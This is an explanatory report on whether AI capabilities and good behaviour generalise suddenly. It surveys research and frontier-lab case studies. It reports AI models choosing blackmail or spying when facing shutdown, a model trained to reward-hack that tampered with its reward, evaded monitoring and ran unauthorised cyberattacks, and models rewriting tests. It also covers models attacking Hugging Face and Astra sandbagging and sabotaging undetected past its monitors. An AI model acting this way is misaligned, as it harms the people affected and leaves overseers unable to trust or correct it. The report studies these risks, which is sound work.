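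How far good behaviour spreads may also depend on whether the model has learned the reasons for it. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment led by Chloe Li that trained models on documents explaining their intended values, then on examples of good behaviour. The team taught two identical models the same cheese preferences after training them on different explanations for those preferences. The model trained on documents that cited pro-American values later leaned towards pro-American policy positions, while the one trained on documents that cited affordability came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion.

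The team then tested scenarios in which an AI agent learns that it will be shut down and could resort to blackmail or spying. Explaining the values first cut the rate of harmful actions from 54% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 68% to 5% in another. But the team did not put the models through reinforcement learning afterwards, the stage at which developers most worry about losing good behaviour.

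### Cheating that stays within graded tasks

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit loopholes in its grading, which is called reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. If emergent misalignment usually occurred, we would expect a model that practised reward hacking to become malicious in general.

Anthropic tried this at scale in August 2026. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to Qi and colleagues, describes how Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments that the company knew were open to cheating. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the model had not shown comparably dangerous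 behaviour before this training, and neither had Anthropic's released models.

Outside graded tasks, however, Hacker-Opus behaved much like an ordinary Claude model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted attempts to persuade it to escape onto the internet. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. But according to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic could get the model to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

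Several explanations are possible. Astral Codex Ten points to the control in which users asked for insecure code, and suggests that a model may not start to resemble a villain if it has an innocent explanation for its actions. *RL creates split personas* similarly observes that models often find an interpretation under which a misaligned action is what the developers wanted. The blogger Nostalgebraist instead proposes that quick habits, such as a writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans appear only where they help achieve a goal. All of these explanations were proposed after the results were known, and nobody has yet run an experiment to distinguish between them.

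The containment is only partly reassuring, because the boundary seems to lie between situations that look graded and those that don't, and plenty of real work looks graded. A coding agent that must make a set of tests pass is in much the same position as a model in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking evaluations. Anthropic had removed the models' hacking safeguards for testing, and it blames both its own security arrangements and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

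### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model can cheat out of habit without reasoning about the grader. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency to work out what the grader rewards and act on it. It could spread through training even if no developer wants it, because it is useful in almost every training task.

*Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, explores this with a toy model. In each training environment:

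Expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about the reward during an attempt, s is its average reward when it does so, and l is its average reward when it relies on ordinary methods. Training makes reward-seeking more common only while s is greater than l. If p starts at 0.001, the model initially practises the ordinary methods in 999 of every 1,000 attempts. This practice can raise l to the level of s while reward-seeking is still rare, so in a single environment the habit may never become common.

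Training in varied environments changes this if the habit transfers between them. Suppose a lesson in one environment counts as a fraction c of a lesson in every other, and that these effects add up. With N similar environments, one lesson in each then has the effect of 1 + (N − 1) × c lessons in each. For 100 environments and c = 0.5, that is 50.5 lessons. A trick that works in only one environment has c = 0, so it gets only one lesson. Varied training can therefore favour reward-seeking even if training in any one environment alone would not, though it takes more environments when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

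The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than ordinary methods. The same reasoning applies to planning and arithmetic, which are also useful in many environments, so varied training should favour them too. If the toy model is roughly right, the kind of training that produces broad, untargeted gains in skill is also the most likely to produce reward-seeking.

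Two later papers put the idea on firmer mathematical ground. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that a developer does not reward but that tend to accompany rewarded behaviour. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, whose main part is:

Change in a trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) ÷ average w

For each answer, z is 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and w is the weight that training gives the answer. Suppose the trait is mentioning the grader, 10% of answers show it, and each training step gives those answers a weight of 1.2 and the others a weight of 1. The trait's frequency would rise to 11.8% after one step and about 91% after 25, although nobody rewarded the trait itself. If no answer shows the trait to begin with, it cannot spread. The full equation closely matched how traits changed in experiments that varied both the trait's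 starting frequency and its correlation with good answers.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

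### Measuring reward-seeking during training

A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one can act identically when the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that its grader prefers a certain coding style while its users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues then measured:

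Grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores its grader and follows its users would have a negative gap. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that others had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

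They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their preference between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. The late version's decision to keep its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

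This matters for the sharp left turn. The late version could pass an honesty test while being honest only because it expects a reward, and it may then stop being honest in a new domain where it expects dishonesty to be rewarded or expects no grading.

However, Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and did not vary the number of environments, so the experiment does not test the prediction about variety. The result may not hold for other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could favour several other motivations about as much as reward-seeking, so a low grader gap would not rule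 them out.

### What the results mean for the claim

The health experiment is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the second premise, that good behaviour stays in the domain where a model learned it. Emergent misalignment also counts against it, since a model's conduct changed in domains far from its training. A weaker version is still plausible, in which good behaviour carries over to new subjects but fails when a model has a strong incentive to succeed, as it did in Hacker-Opus. So when a model gains an unexpected skill, the kind of situation in which it uses the skill may matter more than the skill's subject.

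No experiment here tests the whole claim, because none gave a model a large new ability and then checked whether its existing good behaviour extended to that ability. A developer could do this by comparing versions of a model from before and after it gained an ability that training did not target. The developer would test how each version behaves in the new domain, with and without a visible grader.

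Such a test would have to measure willingness separately from ability. Suppose a model is willing to attack a system without permission in 5% of cases, and its attacks succeed 2% of the time. It will carry out a successful unauthorised attack in 0.1% of cases. If its success rate rises to 70% and its willingness stays the same, the figure becomes 3.5%, 35 times as high. Someone who counted only successful attacks might conclude that the model's alignment had become much worse, even though its willingness to attack had not changed. The 0.1% figure would have been just as misleading, since the model looked safe mainly because it lacked skill.

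## Using comparisons with evolution, physics and human learning

The case for a sharp left turn is based partly on human evolution, and other arguments about unexpected capabilities use comparisons with physics, ecology and psychology. These comparisons are a different kind of evidence from measured transfer. If a model improves at science after training on puzzles, researchers have measured the effect in that model and can test it by changing the training and repeating the run. An analogy applies a conclusion about one system to another, so its strength depends on whether the two systems share the mechanism behind that conclusion.

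Even a doubtful analogy can shift a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI training shares the mechanism behind a sudden change in another system. The forecaster would put the probability of a similar change in AI at 80% if the mechanism is shared and 10% if it is not. The overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%. If experiments then showed that AI training lacks the mechanism, the estimate would fall to 10%, even if the two systems closely resembled each other in other ways.

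### Human evolution

Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet people now use them to do physics. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), notes that humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He expects some AI system to master fields such as physics and bioengineering in a similar way, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He expects the change to be abrupt, because humans with machines sharply outperformed other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

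Humans are enough to prove that a learner can become good at tasks very unlike the ones that shaped it. But training experiments already show this directly for AI, so the comparison adds little. The claim that such abilities appear suddenly is much harder to support with human evolution, because it is a single case that nobody can rerun.

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), attributes the human jump to culture. In other animals, most of what an individual learns is lost when it dies, so the species improves mainly through slow genetic change. Humans pass on part of what they learn. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that survived in the culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes.

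On this account, humans advanced suddenly because nearly everything individuals learned had previously been lost when they died. To recreate the situation, an AI developer would have to give an inner learning process billions of times more computation than the outer process that shapes it, and then delete each inner learner soon afterwards. In one two-level training method that researchers have tried, the inner loop used only 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one, and later work got about the same results with almost no inner loop. Pope still thinks progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research or collect their own training data, but researchers can study those processes directly.

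Pope concludes that if we understand why humans pulled ahead, and that cause is missing from AI development, then we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI progress, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. A commenter on the post replies that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes. Pope's rule seems right when the cause is known, but his account of the human jump is a hypothesis about one event, so a forecaster who is unsure of it can still give the comparison some weight.

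Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope describes only part of how culture works. People pass on ideas, but they also judge which ones make sense and keep building on those. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public AI models did not yet do much of this judging and building, and that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. AI systems have since done so, but software can check a formal proof, and Byrnes was more concerned with fields such as economics or military strategy, where no such checker exists. His version of the argument is easier to test than the original, because researchers could leave a group of AI agents working in one of those fields and see whether their understanding keeps improving.

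Soares accepts that the two processes differ. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains that natural selection has to fit its results into about 750 megabytes of DNA and gains only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts billions or trillions of parameters after every batch of text. The supplement cautions against generic biological analogies.

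*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. The choice of analogy matters because a breeder can notice an unwanted trait and select against it. So far, measured AI progress looks less abrupt than the human case, since even Claude Mythos Preview was only about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend.

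### Phase transitions in physics

Water cools smoothly and then freezes at a particular temperature. People who call a jump in AI ability a phase transition suggest that something similar happens inside a model as it grows or trains. They often cite the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*, which argued that large collections of particles have properties that require new concepts to explain them, even though every particle obeys the same basic laws.

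Anderson's argument gives little support to forecasts of sudden gains. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that a whole system has but its parts lack. For example, solid gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. Emergent properties are often discontinuous and unpredictable, but McKenzie notes that nobody has established that either feature is necessary or sufficient for emergence. A new property can therefore appear gradually, and a sudden jump need not involve a new kind of organisation.

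The comparison with physics holds only if a model has something like temperature, a quantity that researchers can vary until the whole system reorganises. Krakauer and colleagues point out that temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines a huge number of interdependent parameters with text that already contains a great deal of human knowledge. They add that a program may start working only when its last piece is in place, so its performance can jump without any reorganisation.

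Several recent studies have looked for phase transitions in language models anyway. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) treats language models as a version of a standard physics model of interacting spins. It reports one transition as the randomness of text generation changes and another at about 7 billion parameters, above which models show capabilities that smaller ones lack. But Wei and colleagues had already seen a smaller model succeed where larger ones failed, so size alone cannot determine which capabilities appear.

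The effect of scale also depends on the subject. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger model's representation of legal reasoning used 45% fewer dimensions, but its representation of mathematical reasoning showed no such change. If such a change is a phase transition, a model can go through one in some domains and not in others. However, comparing only two sizes so far apart cannot show whether the change was sudden.

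Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, tracked a small model with 3.6 million parameters as it learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. In all five runs, at roughly the same part of training, the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters and the variety of its misspelled words fell sharply. The training error showed no matching jump, so a developer watching only that error would have missed the change. But a word counted as correct only if every letter was right, so the scoring may explain some of the jump.

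The comparison with physics is most convincing when researchers derive the transition instead of inferring it from a curve. Hong and Hong describe work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel on a two-layer network learning modular addition. In their equations, the network has two competing stable states, one in which it memorises the examples and one in which it has learned the rule. As training conditions change, the second state becomes more stable than the first and performance jumps. For that network, the physics describes the mechanism. For larger models, Hong and Hong relay other physicists' warning that "phase transition" is a metaphor, because deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium.

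### Early-warning signals in ecology

In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed possible warning signs of sudden shifts in ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. A clear lake, for example, can absorb more and more fertiliser with little visible effect and then quickly turn murky. In theory, the lake recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches that point. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) attributes the two standard warning signs, growing fluctuations and growing similarity between successive measurements, to this slower recovery.

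A simple equation shows why the two signs go together:

Next deviation = a × current deviation + random disturbance

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. If the disturbances have variance s², the deviations have variance s² ÷ (1 − a²). When a is 0.5, a disturbance halves in one step and the variance of the deviations is 1.3 s². When a is 0.95, a disturbance takes 13 or 14 steps to halve and the variance is 10.3 s². An ecologist who cannot measure a directly can therefore watch for growing variation.

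The equation assumes a system that keeps returning to a resting state while outside conditions slowly change. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) distinguishes this case from two others. A large random shock can push a system out of its state, or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. In both cases, the warning signs may be weak or absent. Results from real ecosystems are mixed. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) cites a whole-ecosystem experiment on early warnings and a study that found them of limited use for lake data.

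AI training fits the assumptions badly. A network's weights are not in a stable state during training, because every step pushes them towards lower error and developers change the data and settings along the way. Successive commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, are also separate systems rather than one system recovering from disturbances, so growing variation in benchmark scores across releases would not mean what it does in a lake.

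### When a borrowed idea becomes a test

An idea from another field can still lead to a useful measurement. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, took the language of phase transitions and critical points and looked for a matching quantity in small networks that grok (generalise long after memorising). They measured how widely a network's internal activity is spread:

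Normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ ÷ log d

The network's final layer has d possible directions of variation, and pₖ is the share of the variation along direction k. The entropy is 1 if all directions share the variation equally and 0 if one direction has all of it. On the main task, networks generalised when the entropy had fallen to about 0.61. In a layer with 128 directions, variation spread evenly over about 19 of them has this entropy.

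In all ten runs, entropy fell sharply before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Truong and colleagues then kept the activity spread out by mixing 10% of another example's representation into each example's own. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps, from an average of about 14,400 steps without the change. When they also kept the size of the weights on its usual path, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, and two of 30 runs did not generalise in the time allowed. This evidence comes from changing how the networks were trained, so an analogy could not have supplied it.

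The experiments also showed the signal's limits. In a simpler type of network, entropy fell but the network never generalised, which would be a false alarm. On a second kind of task, all ten networks generalised, but the rule detected the fall beforehand in only five. Truong and colleagues suggest that those runs were too short for the rule's detection window.

The entropy signal may be useful, but its link to Scheffer's work is weaker than the experiment itself. Truong and colleagues fit the time left before generalisation to the remaining entropy gap raised to the power 1.65, and call this consistent with critical slowing down. By their formula, a gap of 0.10 takes about 5,500 steps to close, with 3,700 spent on the first half and 1,750 on the second, so the entropy falls faster as it nears the threshold. In ecological theory, critical slowing down concerns how quickly a system recovers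 from a disturbance, which they did not measure.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Ping Wang, 2026) uses a method borrowed from a model of earthquakes. The method takes the updates computed during training, lets the largest ones set off simulated avalanches, and measures how avalanche size grows with network size. Networks that later generalised began to differ from those that did not about 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before generalising. But calculating the measure requires comparing networks of several sizes, so a developer could not get it from one large run. The clearest pattern, in which the measure crossed the value expected from random updates, also appeared only after Wang aligned the runs by when they generalised, which nobody knows in advance.

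Interventions can also show where a signal stops applying. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* measures how much the result changes when a network makes two training updates in the opposite order. Increasing this effect made networks generalise about 32% sooner on one language task and 50% sooner on another, but made no difference in modular arithmetic. Suppressing the related updates delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. A second measure, based on how concentrated the path of the weights was, changed before generalisation on two of the tasks and after it on the third. All these networks are tiny, so the results don't establish whether any of the signals works in a large language model.

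### How practice transfers in people

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the common belief that practising one mental skill strengthens the mind in general. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, but improved less at estimating other shapes and sizes than the ones they had practised. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task improves performance on another only to the extent that the two share elements.

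Applied to AI, Thorndike and Woodworth's experiment suggests that unexpected gains should be largest in skills close to the trained one. This resembles the shared sub-skills explanation of transfer, which fits some of the measured results. But the experiment cannot be used to set a limit on transfer in language models, because its participants were adults who practised a modest amount, while a model may take thousands of reinforcement learning steps after pretraining on a large share of public text.

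The way people learn also affects what transfers. Krakauer and colleagues describe research in which monkeys and humans learned associations between symbols. Both could learn by trial and error, and the training produced a similar pattern of brain activity. A spoken explanation could produce that pattern in a human within minutes. Results from repeated practice may therefore underestimate transfer in a learner that can also use explanations.

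Kendiukhov compares training more broadly to child development. Models learn basic patterns first, then grammar, then meaning, and become less able to acquire new capabilities as training goes on, much as brains become less adaptable with age. If the resemblance held, fewer unexpected capabilities should appear late in training. However, children and models might learn in the same order simply because any learner needs words before grammar. Developers could check the prediction by testing saved versions of a model from throughout its training.

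### The general factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general factor lay behind their scores. AI models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated in a similar way, which is why a capability index can summarise a model in one number. This correlation does not by itself show that models have a general intelligence, or that a gain in one domain will raise all the others.

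The human evidence contradicts the second part. People's test scores show a general factor, but practising one task does little to improve performance on distant ones. The factor describes how people differ from one another, so it doesn't show how far one person's training will transfer to other tasks.

A simple model shows how a factor can appear without any transfer. Suppose each AI model's scores in hacking and biology are:

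Hacking = x + e₁ and Biology = x + e₂

Here x stands for the developer's total investment in the model, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated influences on each skill. If x has a variance of 4 across models and e₁ and e₂ each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two scores is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. Among models with equal investment, the correlation is zero. Training a model on hacking alone would leave its biology score unchanged.

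Something like this probably accounts for part of the factor in AI benchmarks. Newer models tend to have more data, more computation and better training methods all at once, and their developers often try to improve scores on the same tests. Kearns found that the main factor on one leaderboard was largely a proxy for model size. People vary much less in brain size than AI models do in parameter count, and nobody designed people to score well on intelligence tests.

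Even in people, a general factor in test scores need not come from a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such a factor would appear if each test drew on many small, independent elements and the tests shared some of them. To learn whether the general factor in AI reflects real transfer, researchers could check whether it persists among models of similar size and age, and compare it with a transfer matrix.

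### Fire alarms

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* concerns how people react to signals. It draws on an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

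The students could all see the smoke, so they did not lack evidence. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He predicted that no event would do this for advanced AI, and that people would keep waiting for others to react first.

This comparison is more likely than the others to involve a shared mechanism, because both cases are about people. But Latané and Darley tested students in a room, who lacked the commercial reasons to wait that AI companies have. The comparison also doesn't show how dangerous a model is, since people might ignore a surprising gain that is strong evidence of danger or panic over one that is weak evidence.

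### What each comparison can contribute

| Comparison | What it can suggest | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| **Human evolution** | A learner can become good at tasks far from those that shaped it | That gains in AI will be sudden, or when they will come |
| **Phase transitions** | Internal changes may occur that the training error does not reveal | That a jump in scores comes from a reorganised network, or that one threshold applies to all models |
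| **Ecological warning signs** | Researchers could disturb a network during training and time its recovery | That growing variation in benchmark scores precedes a new skill |
| **Practice in people** | Testers should look first at tasks that share elements with the training | How far a skill will spread in a particular model |
| **The general factor** | A model that is strong on many tests may be strong on untried ones | That training in one domain will improve the others |
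| **Fire alarms** | People may hesitate even when the evidence is strong | Whether a particular gain is dangerous |

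## Deciding whether to escalate, and how far

Deciding in advance which results will lead to which response is one way to reduce hesitation. The leading AI companies have written safety frameworks for this purpose. These set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must escalate in a stated way. Escalation means any step beyond routine handling, from extra tests to a pause in development.

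### Whether the rules respond to surprise

The main documents on escalation are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. All four concentrate on listed dangers, and none requires a delay just because a capability gain was surprising.

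| Document | Main dangers listed | What a surprising gain leads to by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** (version 3.4, July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | A published risk analysis, if Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed |
| **OpenAI** (version 2, April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Tests against the listed thresholds, if the model might plausibly reach one |
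| **Google DeepMind** (version 3, September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research | No separate response, but alert levels in its tests give notice before a model reaches a listed threshold |
| **EU code of practice** (July 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Developers must include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour, and assess any serious risk they find |

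OpenAI applies its framework to every major new model and to "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". (A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one.) Staff can therefore skip the full tests for a minor update unless it turns out to be much more capable than they expected.

The tests look for two levels of danger. A model at the High level could make existing kinds of severe harm much easier to cause, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat. In hacking, that includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High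 threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards work.

OpenAI can add a new danger to its list only if there is a plausible path to severe harm and a way to measure progress along it. The harm must also be impossible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions are sensible for a permanent category, but a newly discovered, unexpected skill will rarely meet them, because there has been little time to work out what harm it could do.

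Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. Whether it requires a published risk analysis depends on how a model compares with earlier models, not with forecasts. A large gain would therefore trigger the requirement even if everyone had predicted it, but a surprising gain in one narrow skill might not.

The threshold for automated research is closer to a rule about surprise. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if AI progress runs at double both the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend, but Anthropic attributed the gain to causes other than automation and concluded, with less confidence than for any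 earlier model, that the model had not crossed the threshold. Under this rule, the developer's explanation for a surprise can matter as much as the size of the surprise.

Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The version that took effect in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause.

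According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act draw on these company frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI says it applies the processes described there to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. The company's own rules therefore govern much of the response to a surprise during training or internal testing.

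### Acting on precursor skills

A threshold placed at the dangerous capability itself leaves little time to respond. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix propose breaking each dangerous capability into precursor skills and sorting these into zones by how close they are to the full capability. Developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests revealed it, before releasing the model. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as models came closer to the full capability, and share it with their counterparts abroad.

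For hacking, a developer might report when a model can reliably find flaws, again when it can exploit simple ones, and again when it can complete a whole attack. These reports would give the government time to warn the people who maintain important software, and give the developer time to build safeguards. None of them would need to trigger a delay.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reaches a similar conclusion about a hypothetical US government project to build human-level AI. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the threshold for pausing. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends an emergency channel for surprises, modelled on a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent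 warnings to the president. In its first year, that system cut the time it took for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Precursor reports suit dangers whose components people already understand. They would not help with a skill that nobody had thought to list, and the last step, combining the components, could still happen suddenly. But reporting takes so little effort that a developer could add a general category for any large gain it had not forecast.

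### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

Anthropic's first escalation over Mythos Preview came before it knew how well the model could hack. Early signs suggested that the model would be very capable in general, so Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It had never done this before. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026, the day the new version of the scaling policy took effect.

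Further testing showed how good the model was at attacking software. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected partners that maintain important software, and only for security work. It said its scaling policy did not require this restriction.

The decision was sensible, since Anthropic had seen the model write working exploits and did not yet have the safeguards for a general release. But it came from the judgement of the company's leaders, and a company with the same written policy could have released the model to everyone without breaking its own rules on hacking.

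Anthropic also had weaker evidence than it wanted for its other decisions about the model. Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the tests that give clear scores, so the company relied more on trends in its capability index and on reports from staff who used the model. It described the trends as very noisy and the reports as subjective.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

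Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had a warning that it handled far too lightly. Models in training had used flaws to cheat, and OpenAI patched those flaws and then resumed training. According to the timeline CSIS cites, someone had accidentally given the models impossible tasks, and nobody had told them to hack anything.

The patch dealt with the particular flaws, but not with the impossible tasks that had encouraged cheating or the models' willingness to break rules to complete them. CSIS criticises OpenAI for failing to address these signals in the design of its training and tests. A stronger response would have been to stop the affected runs, remove the impossible tasks, cut off the channel the agents used to coordinate, and check in a small, isolated run whether the behaviour came back. However, the timeline is second-hand, and the warning looks clearer in hindsight.

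Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products during the July test. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. This is somewhat reassuring about its public products, but it also means that a dangerous model may be least restrained while its developer is measuring how dangerous it is. The developer then has to rely mainly on isolation and monitoring.

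OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It isolated risky work more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Some of these changes address the weaknesses that the earlier cheating had exposed, but OpenAI made them only after its models had harmed another company.

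### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI acted much earlier with its next major model. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but internal tests in early August showed large gains in coding and hacking. The main decisions were:

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" that Astra is at the Critical level for hacking. It pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules. |
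| 18 August | OpenAI reports that it has paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run under new safety and security requirements. |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is at the Critical level, the first model it has placed there. |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. |

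The wording of the first announcement matters. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. This gave the company more than three weeks to prepare before it reached a firm conclusion.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI continued some Astra training and testing in systems that met the new security rules, but delayed a lot of other work. Whether this satisfied a rule to "halt further development" depends on whether OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then, and OpenAI itself makes that judgement.

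OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final classification. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of that material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into complete attacks.

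The case for releasing Astra anyway depended on the safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity and at first offered the most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers.

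Those results are encouraging, but one safeguard had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected too. OpenAI points out that testers had asked for this behaviour and that Astra broke fewer safety rules overall. Still, the release relied partly on monitors that Astra could sometimes evade.

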